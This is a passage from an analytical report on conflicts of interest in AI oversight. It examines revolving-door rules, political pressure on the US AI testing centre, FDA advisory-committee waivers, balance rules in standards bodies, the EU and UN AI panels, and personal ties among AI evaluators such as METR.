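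None of these bans would stop Ruth from starting work at the developer on Monday. If CAISI and the developer were still disputing her test, the permanent ban would stop her from ever speaking for the company in that dispute. She could still help a colleague prepare for meetings about it, as long as she didn't share the government's confidential information. The permanent ban applies to specific matters with identifiable parties, so it would not normally cover a broad policy such as a national AI strategy.

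Section 207 mainly prevents former officials from exploiting their government contacts. It does much less to stop a current official from going easy on a developer because she would like to work there. Other federal rules require her to withdraw from matters affecting a company once she starts discussing a job with it, but by then she might have been hoping for that job for a year.

Several officials have made such moves. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), left in February 2025 after the change of president and later joined Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, lists four other Biden officials whom Anthropic has hired, including Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's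 first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, long after even the two-year ban would have expired for him.

Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser in 2025, joined OpenAI in July 2026. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Ball had left the White House in August 2025, so if he counted as a senior official, the one-year ban on lobbying his old office would have ended within weeks of his joining OpenAI. He also often criticises both the AI industry and the government in public, so quiet favours are unlikely in his case.

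These moves do not show that any of the officials favoured a future employer while in government. Financial News reports the suspicion that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation, but also says that hiring people who understand the government's concerns can make a company safer. The companies also spend money on lobbying. Revolving Door Project puts Anthropic's federal lobbying spending at $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than a third of CAISI's annual funding.

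Britain relies on guidance more than on criminal law. For up to two years after leaving government, ministers and civil servants must seek advice or permission under the Business Appointment Rules before taking certain outside jobs. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases. Critics called the committee toothless because it could publish its advice but not punish anyone who ignored it.

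The government abolished the committee that month and split its work between the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, who now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which deals with the most senior officials and with special advisers. Ministers who seriously break the rules may have to give back their severance pay. Departments still decide most cases below the top grades, so an ordinary tester at the AI Security Institute would apply to the department that runs it. That department knows the work well, but it also has to recruit testers, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

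Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain set up Hogarth's taskforce, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025. His case went through the old system, and the committee advised him not to lobby the British government for the company until July 2026, two years after he left office. The rules on leaving office could not have solved Clifford's problem, because he was trying to hold both jobs at once.

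Longer bans would make a future job at a developer less tempting, but they would also make recruitment harder, as a cooling-off period would for embedded evaluators. The people who still applied to CAISI might include more who could not have got a job at a developer anyway.

### Arriving from a company

Federal ethics rules usually keep a new official out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year, unless the agency gives permission. An order by President Biden extended this to two years for his appointees, but President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office.

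Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was CAISI's shortest-serving director, lasting less than a week in April 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, sources told The Washington Post that the administration pushed him out because of his past at Anthropic, which it was fighting at the time. Accounts differ on whether he resigned or was dismissed.

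One reasonable objection to appointing someone like Burns is that a director who must stay out of Anthropic matters for a year cannot do a large part of the job, because Anthropic makes some of the most capable models. But the government knew where Burns had worked when it hired him, and it could have assigned Anthropic's models to a deputy. If the Post's sources are right, the administration objected more to the company than to the conflict of interest, and a former employee of a developer on better terms with the White House might have kept the job.

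### Political pressure on CAISI

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after about three months. Nobody gave a reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), so his exit is not evidence of either a conflict of interest or political interference. Arvind Raman took over (Mullick 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was also serving as acting director.

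By then the White House was becoming more involved with the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

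On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that, according to two former government officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

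An informal reporting line makes it harder for Congress or the public to know who asked for a change to a report. Its supporters have a point about money, and governments can ignore a small office inside a large department. In July, the White House left CAISI out of the agencies it named for Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws. But a formal transfer with published terms could give the office the same prominence as an informal line.

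Political pressure may also work against a company, a danger the critics' fear doesn't cover. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of "fearmongering", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. The same department runs the centre that tests those models. In a dispute like that, officials might welcome an alarming finding about Anthropic as much as a reassuring one about a company they liked.

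Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. By contrast, the government's car-safety agency publishes its crash-test data, so a car maker or consumer group can challenge a rating.

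The centre also depends on the companies it tests. Developers' first agreements to share details of their models with it were voluntary, and so is the safety pact that Trump asked them to join in September 2026. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is different from paying for a test, and a well-funded centre could be harder on OpenAI. But an agency that needs a company's help to get access to models and secure funding has some of the same reasons METR described to avoid offending that company.

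A staff member at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could sell her shares and promise never to join a developer, but still have a superior who wanted a different answer. Recusal would not solve this, because she would still report to that superior. Publishing her results on a fixed schedule would help more, because the superior would then have to overrule her in public.

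## How do advisory panels and standards committees treat members with industry ties?

Advisory bodies handle industry ties in two main ways. Some exclude people with a financial interest in the matter, as American drug committees usually do. Others, such as the committees that write technical standards, openly include company representatives and rely on the other members to balance them. AI panels vary widely. The EU's scientific panel bars people who work for AI providers, the UN's includes several such people, and the US President's science council consists mostly of technology executives and investors.

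US federal law allows advisory committees to include two kinds of member. Special government employees give their own best judgement, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to them. Representatives speak for a group, such as drug manufacturers, and the law does not apply to them because everybody knows whose views they represent.

### How the FDA screens its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 30 committees of outside experts, which often vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug, though the agency makes the final decision. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes how the FDA screens members. Before a meeting, each member fills in a confidential form listing investments, grants, contracts and consulting work linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA staff look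 for financial conflicts and for what the agency calls appearance issues, such as a close relationship with someone who stands to gain. They rely on what members tell them and do not check other sources.

A member with a financial conflict either stays out of the meeting or gets a waiver. One kind of waiver requires that the interest be too small to matter, which is the test the White House counsel applied to David Sacks. The other kind is specific to advisory committees and requires only that the need for the member's services outweigh the potential conflict. This test is looser because a large interest can pass if the member's expertise is scarce enough. The FDA must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. It can also authorise a member who might appear biased to take part, but it doesn't publish those decisions.

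GAO examined the two committees that review opioids. For 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations to members. Fifteen led to recusals, one to a waiver and seven to appearance authorisations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA noted that this was less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate. By that measure, Ruth's $40,000 could be too much if it were most of her savings, while a rich colleague with the same holding would pass.

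Conflicts are more common on the committee that reviews cancer drugs, perhaps because leading cancer specialists so often work with the companies that develop the drugs. The committee had 57 recusals and 24 waivers from 673 invitations.

Critics have long doubted that excluding members with industry ties is practical. An older National Academies report said the law had become so broad that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched", which forced the FDA to consider waivers at almost every meeting. The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers* reports that an FDA-commissioned analysis concluded that conflict-free committees would be slow and expensive to assemble and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified people.

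Waivers became rarer after Congress capped their number in 2007, and they stayed rare after it lifted the cap in 2012. From 2015 to 2024, no more than about 4 percent of meeting participants had waivers in any year. The committees kept meeting, so the practical objection looks overstated for medicine, although these figures don't show whether the advice got worse.

Exclusion also applies only to voting members. A drug committee may include a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict rules, and companies whose products are under review can send speakers. At the opioid meetings, members of the public gave 137 presentations. Several speakers disclosed that the drug's maker had paid for their travel or asked them to come, and 28 presentations included no disclosure statement. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose but cannot require it. This gap would be less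 tolerable if the speakers could vote, but it is acceptable because the committee needs to hear from people who know the drug, and it can discount what they say.

### Do members with ties vote differently?

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes on drug questions, cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97. If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, these ratios would correspond to votes in favour from about 60 percent of the first group and 83 percent of the second.

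Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties. One explanation is that their interests cancelled out. Another is that a specialist whom every company wants to hire cannot depend much on any one of them.

As with the doctors who accepted meals, the preference may have come before the tie, because a company is likely to invite people who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board. Biased votes also don't necessarily change the outcome. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the 221 drug committee meetings that Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied. Removing the conflicted votes would usually have made the tally less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority.

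I don't expect the finding about multiple ties to carry over to most AI panels, even though many AI experts have worked with several developers. A drug committee usually judges one company's product, and that company's rivals may gain if the product fails. An AI panel often considers a question that affects every frontier developer in the same way, such as whether to require audits. If a member consults for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of those ties is a reason to prefer a mild answer.

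### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should get which vaccines. He wrote in The Wall Street Journal that persistent conflicts of interest had made the committee "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine".

The complaint had some historical basis. In 2000 a congressional committee criticised the vaccine advisers' ties to manufacturers, including the ties of members who had backed a rotavirus vaccine that its maker later withdrew. But conflicts had become much rarer by the time Kennedy acted. In August 2025 Genevieve Kanter, who had written the study of drug committee votes, and her colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that the proportion of the vaccine committee's members with a declared conflict had fallen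 from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding, and very few involved personal income such as consulting fees or shares.

Kennedy also relied on a 2009 review by the health department's inspector general, which found that 97 percent of the disclosure forms it examined had at least one omission. The review covered advisers across the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not only this committee, and an omission is not itself a conflict of interest.

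His choice of replacements weakened the case further. Two of the eight people he named that week, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine maker, and money from a company's opponents is also a secondary interest. A third appointee withdrew during the review of his financial holdings, so the ordinary screening process could still handle members individually.

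We can't know Kennedy's motives any better than Ruth's, and he may sincerely have believed that the committee was compromised. But dismissing the whole committee did not fit that problem. If one member in twenty has a conflict, a health secretary can recuse or replace that member. Dismissing everyone makes more sense if the secretary wants different advice. Conflict rules can therefore serve as a pretext, and the accusation works as one because it sounds like a defence of independence.

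Clear rules make it easier to spot when a conflict of interest is a pretext for dismissing a panel member. If a panel has a published threshold and someone must make a written finding about each member, outsiders can compare a dismissal with the rule. The FDA has little protection against such pretexts. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it identifies members' financial conflicts, and as of March 2026 it had not replaced that guidance. It has also begun to convene "expert panels", including five in 2025, which it treats as exempt from the federal law on advisory committees.

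### Balance in standards bodies

A technical standard is a document of common rules or specifications that a recognised body approves by consensus. Companies help write most standards. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) describes the American approach as led by the private sector, with government, universities and civil society groups also taking part. Excluding companies would remove many of the people who know what is technically feasible and most of those who will have to follow the standard.

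The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American standards. It requires them to seek a balance of interests in the group that votes, and to prevent any one interest from dominating. By its traditional test, no category of interest may hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other. The usual categories are producers, users and people with a general interest, such as academics. The committee must also consider objections and allow appeals.

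On a 24-member committee writing a safety standard for AI agents, developers could therefore have at most eight seats. How much this limit achieves depends on how members are categorized. Another eight seats could go to companies that build products on the developers' models and also want a standard that is cheap to meet. A professor whose laboratory runs on a developer's grant would probably count as general interest. The limit is also flexible, because a committee that fails the balance test only has to try to recruit the missing groups, and ANSI can approve a different definition of balance.

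ISO, the international standards body, balances its committees by country instead. Each country has one national standards body, which gets one vote on each committee it joins. That body typically settles its position in a national committee where companies, officials and others can take part. Experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standards. ISO sets no global limit on the share of these experts who come from companies, and a multinational with offices in ten countries can try to influence ten national positions.

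The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also work through national delegations. EU law requires them to encourage participation by small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent these interests. Those organisations can attend and comment but cannot vote on the final standard.

### The dispute over Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not frontier models. But they matter a great deal to companies because the law presumes that a product complies if it follows a standard the European Commission has accepted.

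In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. The group argued that the EU had handed decisions about fundamental rights to a private process that large technology companies dominate.

Defenders of the system reply that the number of industry members doesn't show how decisions are made. National bodies, not individual experts, vote on the final text, and drafts go out for public comment first. The Commission can also refuse to give a standard legal effect. They add that companies supply knowledge regulators lack, and that civil society groups are free to join through their national bodies.

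The first part of this reply is sound, but it understates the influence of whoever writes the first draft. Suppose a working group has to define when a hiring system is accurate enough. The drafter chooses how to measure accuracy, and a national body with two months to comment on 80 pages may change the threshold without questioning the measure. The freedom to join is also little use to a charity that cannot spare an employee for years of meetings, while a large company can assign several people to them full-time.

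Corporate Europe Observatory's figure is also weak because it groups very different companies together. For example, a hospital supplier that buys AI may want strict standards for the firms that sell it. The committee could look dominated by business in this count and still pass ANSI's test if its corporate members were divided between producers and users.

Lane notes that there is no shared method for measuring whether developing a standard advances innovation or trust, so nobody can yet settle the argument with results. This makes the evidence that balanced membership works weaker than the evidence that industry ties affect votes on drug committees.

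### Where the AI panels fall

The rules for the two international panels come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Executive orders created the two American bodies.

| Panel | Who may not join | What members must declare | What the public sees |
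|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (60 members) | Employees of AI providers, and people with a contract with one that could affect their independence | Any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably seem to, including close relatives' circumstances | Names, CVs and declarations of interests |
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | UN employees | All financial, professional and personal conflicts, at nomination and throughout the term | Names and short biographies; the resolution does not require the UN to publish declarations |
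| US President's science council (13 members appointed in March 2026) | Nobody because of a company tie | The order adds nothing to general federal ethics law | Names; agencies must generally release any conflict waivers |
| US homeland security AI board (22 initial members, 2024) | Nobody because of a company tie | The order added nothing to general federal ethics law | Names and posts |

### The EU panel

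The EU panel is the closest of the four to the exclusion design. It advises the European AI Office on general-purpose models and can formally warn the office that a model poses a systemic risk. A warning can lead the Commission to demand documents from the developer or test the model, so a member with a stake in a developer could do serious damage.

According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's first draft would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, but the final version requires only independence from AI providers. That change was probably sensible, since a ban on every conflict would be hard to apply and easy to abuse.

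The narrower rule leaves gaps because it bars jobs and contracts but not shares, which members only have to declare. It also covers only current ties, so Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, can serve. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations. The contracts are presumably Apollo's and not his own, but an adverse finding about a client could still cost his organisation money.

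As a second safeguard, the Commission can consider conflicts when it chooses panel members for each task, so it could keep Hobbhahn off work on one of Apollo's clients. If it did not, anyone could read the declarations it publishes and ask why. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the independence rules. It can also act on interests that might merely "be perceived" as compromising. That power is broad enough to be used as a pretext, but publication would make such misuse harder to hide.

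Companies can argue their case in a separate Advisory Forum. MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed the forum's 174 members, who come from civil society, academia and industry, on the same day as the panel. The EU thus excludes people with industry ties from its technical panel but lets industry be openly represented in its wider consultation.

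### The UN panel

The UN's panel has a similar job. It assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but does not make policy. Its founding resolution bars UN staff from membership but allows company staff. No more than two members may share an employer, but there is no limit on the total number from industry.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says that four of the forty members have their primary posts at large American technology companies, and doubts whether the panel can be free of their influence. Those four cannot outvote the other thirty-six, but they could still have a large effect on a chapter about their own employers' models if few other members knew the subject.

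A draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, whereas the final resolution requires it. But the resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures or when a member must step aside, and it leaves the panel to write its own procedures.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, included no declarations of members' interests. The report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues added that this was not evidence of capture. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing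 committee review them. The AI panel could adopt either practice. Tucker and colleagues recommended publishing declarations, along with a conflicts committee and recusal rules.

The matter came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A link through a donor is usually weaker than a salary from a developer, but it can be harder to discover. The UN had listed members' jobs at Google DeepMind and Meta on its website, while readers may never learn about a grant unless someone publishes the declarations.

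Panel members can also face pressure from governments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. A ban on company employees would not address a member's dependence on a government.

### The two American bodies

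The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises on far more than AI, but its work includes the report on AI risks that Trump requested. The White House named 13 members in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), with Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. R&D World counts seven chief executives or co-founders of technology companies and two technology investors.

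The American Institute of Physics found only one university scientist among the 13 people appointed to President Trump's science and technology advisory council, and called the membership a striking departure from earlier councils. The White House said it would appoint more members, up to 24 in all, so the balance could change. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) notes that the council's founding order asks for "diverse perspectives and expertise". The order does not limit how many members may represent any one interest.

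The council has no members from consumer groups, unions or independent safety research to balance those from industry. Its defenders could reasonably argue that a president needs to hear from people who build AI, and that nobody will mistake Zuckerberg for a neutral scientist. But being open about members' industry ties only helps readers see how the advice may be biased, without reducing that bias. The White House cancelled or delayed the panel's work after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026).

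The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was closer to balanced. The Biden administration set it up in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google joined, alongside civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. By a simple count, 13 of the 22 initial members ran companies or large divisions of them. Some of those companies, such as Delta Air Lines, mainly use AI rather than develop frontier models, so their interests differed from OpenAI's.

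In November 2024 the board's work led to a voluntary framework that divided safety responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. The companies were helping to define their own responsibilities. The Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

### Finding facts and writing rules

Excluding members with a financial stake suits fact-finding better than balancing them with critics. Whether a model can help an unskilled person break into a network is a question of fact, and a panel that pairs a developer's employee with a critic of the company may answer it according to which of them argues better. People with a current financial stake should give evidence and correct errors, but not vote on the finding or write it.

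A committee that writes rules must decide how much delay or expense a safety measure is worth, and facts alone cannot settle that. The people who would bear the delay or expense have a legitimate claim to take part, as do those whom a weak rule would put at risk. A committee without any developers might also require a test that nobody can run. For writing rules, a balanced committee is therefore the better design, provided that developers cannot form a majority and the groups opposing them can afford to attend.

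Some decisions require both factual findings and value judgments. For example, a standard for cyberattack tests has to specify how many attempts a model gets, which depends on both how real attackers behave and how much risk the public should accept. An independent panel could report how results change with the number of attempts, and a balanced committee could then choose the number.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a similar division before the UN chose its own design. The proposed expert committee would have had no direct ties to industry or government, and there would have been separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. Working groups could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. That exception would keep scarce expertise available, though the specialists would do less harm if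 they advised a working group than if they wrote its conclusions.

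## Do friendships, past jobs and beliefs count as conflicts?

Few people would let an evaluator judge her husband's company, even if neither of them owned a share in it. Whether beliefs count as conflicts is much more contentious. Some medical ethicists want experts to declare their convictions alongside their investments, while others think this weakens the rules on financial conflicts. The dispute matters for AI because many evaluators, funders and company staff have worked at the same places, know one another socially and hold similar views about the dangers of AI.

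### The dispute in medicine

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, but the judge considered the other side's unpaid experts more biased because they had dedicated their careers to their research. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with this case. If strong beliefs count as a conflict of interest, a tobacco company can use that rule to discredit the people who have studied tobacco longest.

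Bero and Grundy give three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

- People can in principle get rid of a conflict. A scientist can sell her shares but cannot shed her training.
- A conflict pushes in a predictable direction. A sponsor's money favours the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of an argument.
- A conflict can spread far beyond one person, as when a company sponsors research across a whole field.

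Under these rules, personal relationships can be conflicts of interest, but beliefs and experience are not. Relationships can count because people usually help their friends, and because an institution can change who supervises whom. The effects of these relationships rarely spread far, though.

Bero and Grundy worry that if every expert seems to have a dozen conflicts, institutions will stop trying to remove conflicts and just collect forms. They also cite an analysis of people the FDA excluded from its advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". In each case the committee's decision favoured industry, and the FDA had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug.

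On the other side, *Understanding “interests”* points out that Adam Smith, Jeremy Bentham and Max Weber recognised interests other than money, and concludes that definitions of conflicts of interest should too. *Beyond Money*, which is about doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide treatments such as abortion, argues that moral interests may be stronger than financial ones. A doctor's self-respect and standing among like-minded colleagues can depend on those moral interests.

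NICE, the British body that issues guidance on treatments, has rules that cover any "personal non-pecuniary interest". Under the definition reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, this can include holding office in an advocacy group or having reached a clear opinion about a treatment through research.

### When beliefs act like money

Under the NICE definition, if Ruth had spent three years studying whether AI models help attackers and had concluded that they do, she would have an interest to declare, while a colleague who had never studied the question would have none. Asking her to declare it does little harm, but excluding her would remove the person who knows most about the question. The FDA cases also suggest that such exclusions may mostly affect critics.

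Bero and Grundy's first rule also has weaknesses. Many conflict-of-interest policies cover recent employment, even though nobody can undo a past job. Whether someone can get rid of an interest affects which remedy will work, but not how strongly it sways them.

Their second rule works for scientists in general, whose beliefs differ, but less well for a group that mostly agrees, because its members' errors don't cancel out. If donors who share the group's view also fund the organisations that employ its members, the view can spread much as Bero and Grundy describe for corporate sponsorship. Shared beliefs could therefore distort findings in a small field with few funders, in much the same way as money does.

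But a belief may be well founded, which is the best reason to treat it differently from money. Ruth's research gives her reason to expect certain results, while owning $40,000 of shares gives her no evidence about whether the model is safe.

### Marriage and friendship

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2023, while he was considering work on safety standards for AI companies, he disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder and had worked at OpenAI. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80 percent of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He wrote that he regularly mentioned the conflict at the start of meetings, and that he might only give advice, without formal powers, or decide that he could not work on standards at all.

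This disclosure was unusually full and included the pledge's weakness, but a large financial interest remained. A couple who owned $100 million of shares and gave away 80 percent would still have $20 million in the company. Even the pledged shares could affect their judgement, because a higher share price would mean more money for causes they cared about.

Karnofsky also argued that AI companies' employees would advise on standards, and that although their conflict was more direct than his, it did not exclude them from the conversation. This is a good reason to hear his advice, but not to give him a deciding vote. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

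Open Philanthropy's written conflict-of-interest policy covered personal and professional ties as well as financial ones. Staff who investigated grants had to list any family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests might overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decided which ties mattered. The investigator could have to tell the people approving the grant about a tie, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw.

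The published recusal rules of Apollo Research and AEF-1 cover only financial interests. An evaluator whose best friend runs the developer's safety team could comply with both and still judge that friend's work.

How strictly the Open Philanthropy policy treats a tie depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available. In a field where most people know each other, there may be no such reviewer, so the policy is most lenient where friendships are most common. This weakness would matter in AI evaluation too.

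Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer about the seat itself, and there is no evidence that the marriage affected the findings. But people usually discuss a board seat before they accept it, so a rule on household ties should also cover posts that a spouse is negotiating.

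METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably bar METR from judging Anthropic, since an auditor who has lived with or dated someone at the client generally has a conflict. The comparison supports keeping staff with close ties to a company off assessments of that company. It is a weaker reason to exclude all of METR, unless those staff run METR or sign off its reports.

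### Past jobs and job offers

AEF-1 includes a checklist question about whether any evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

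Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and appears among the contributors to its safety document for GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a report by Transluce, another evaluator, that assessed GPT-4o.

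None of this shows that anyone biased a finding. In the first case, Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist question did not cover them. METR deserves credit for that, but the question was too narrow. The job talks are the most worrying of the three cases because the evaluator could still gain or lose something depending on the result.

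A past job can also bias someone against a former employer. People who resign over safety may be the best-informed critics a company has, but they may also want to prove that they were right to leave. A time limit would cover bias in either direction, so nobody would have to work out which way a particular person is biased.

### The monoculture charge

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier developers' employees. They say the two groups often share friends, professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, and warn that this could produce an ideological "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny.

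A monoculture could leave some harms untested. If everyone in the field worries mainly about biological weapons and loss of control, nobody may think to test whether a model wrongly denies people unemployment benefits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation is already moving in this direction. Two of them run an initiative that provides the broader testing they recommend, so they also have an interest in the question, though that does not make them wrong.

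Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the funding behind these shared views. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, is one of Coefficient Giving's main funders and was an early investor in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer removes most of the personal gain, but it gives the charity an institutional conflict like the OpenAI Foundation's.

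Bak-Coleman's map shows who is connected to whom, but it doesn't show that any connection altered a result. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them. Most would probably be suspicious. The analogy is imperfect, because many donors who fund AI evaluation say they do so because they fear the technology. Few people would expect an oil company's shareholders to fund research into whether oil might end civilisation.

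METR's policy already includes a test for such suspicions. Staff write down a conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but staff have to guess how the outsider would answer. People who share a social circle may guess badly, so METR could ask some outsiders.

The usual reply to the charge of monoculture is that few other people have the skills. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is partly right, because someone who has trained large models will often be better at bringing out a new model's capabilities. But judging whether a break-in on a practice network resembles a real attack takes a security specialist, and many of those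 have never worked for an AI developer. The shortage of skills justifies hiring former insiders to run the tests, but not relying on them alone to interpret the results.

### Expecting catastrophe, or rapid progress

Critics also attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. The critics fear that people who already expect a disaster will find evidence of one.

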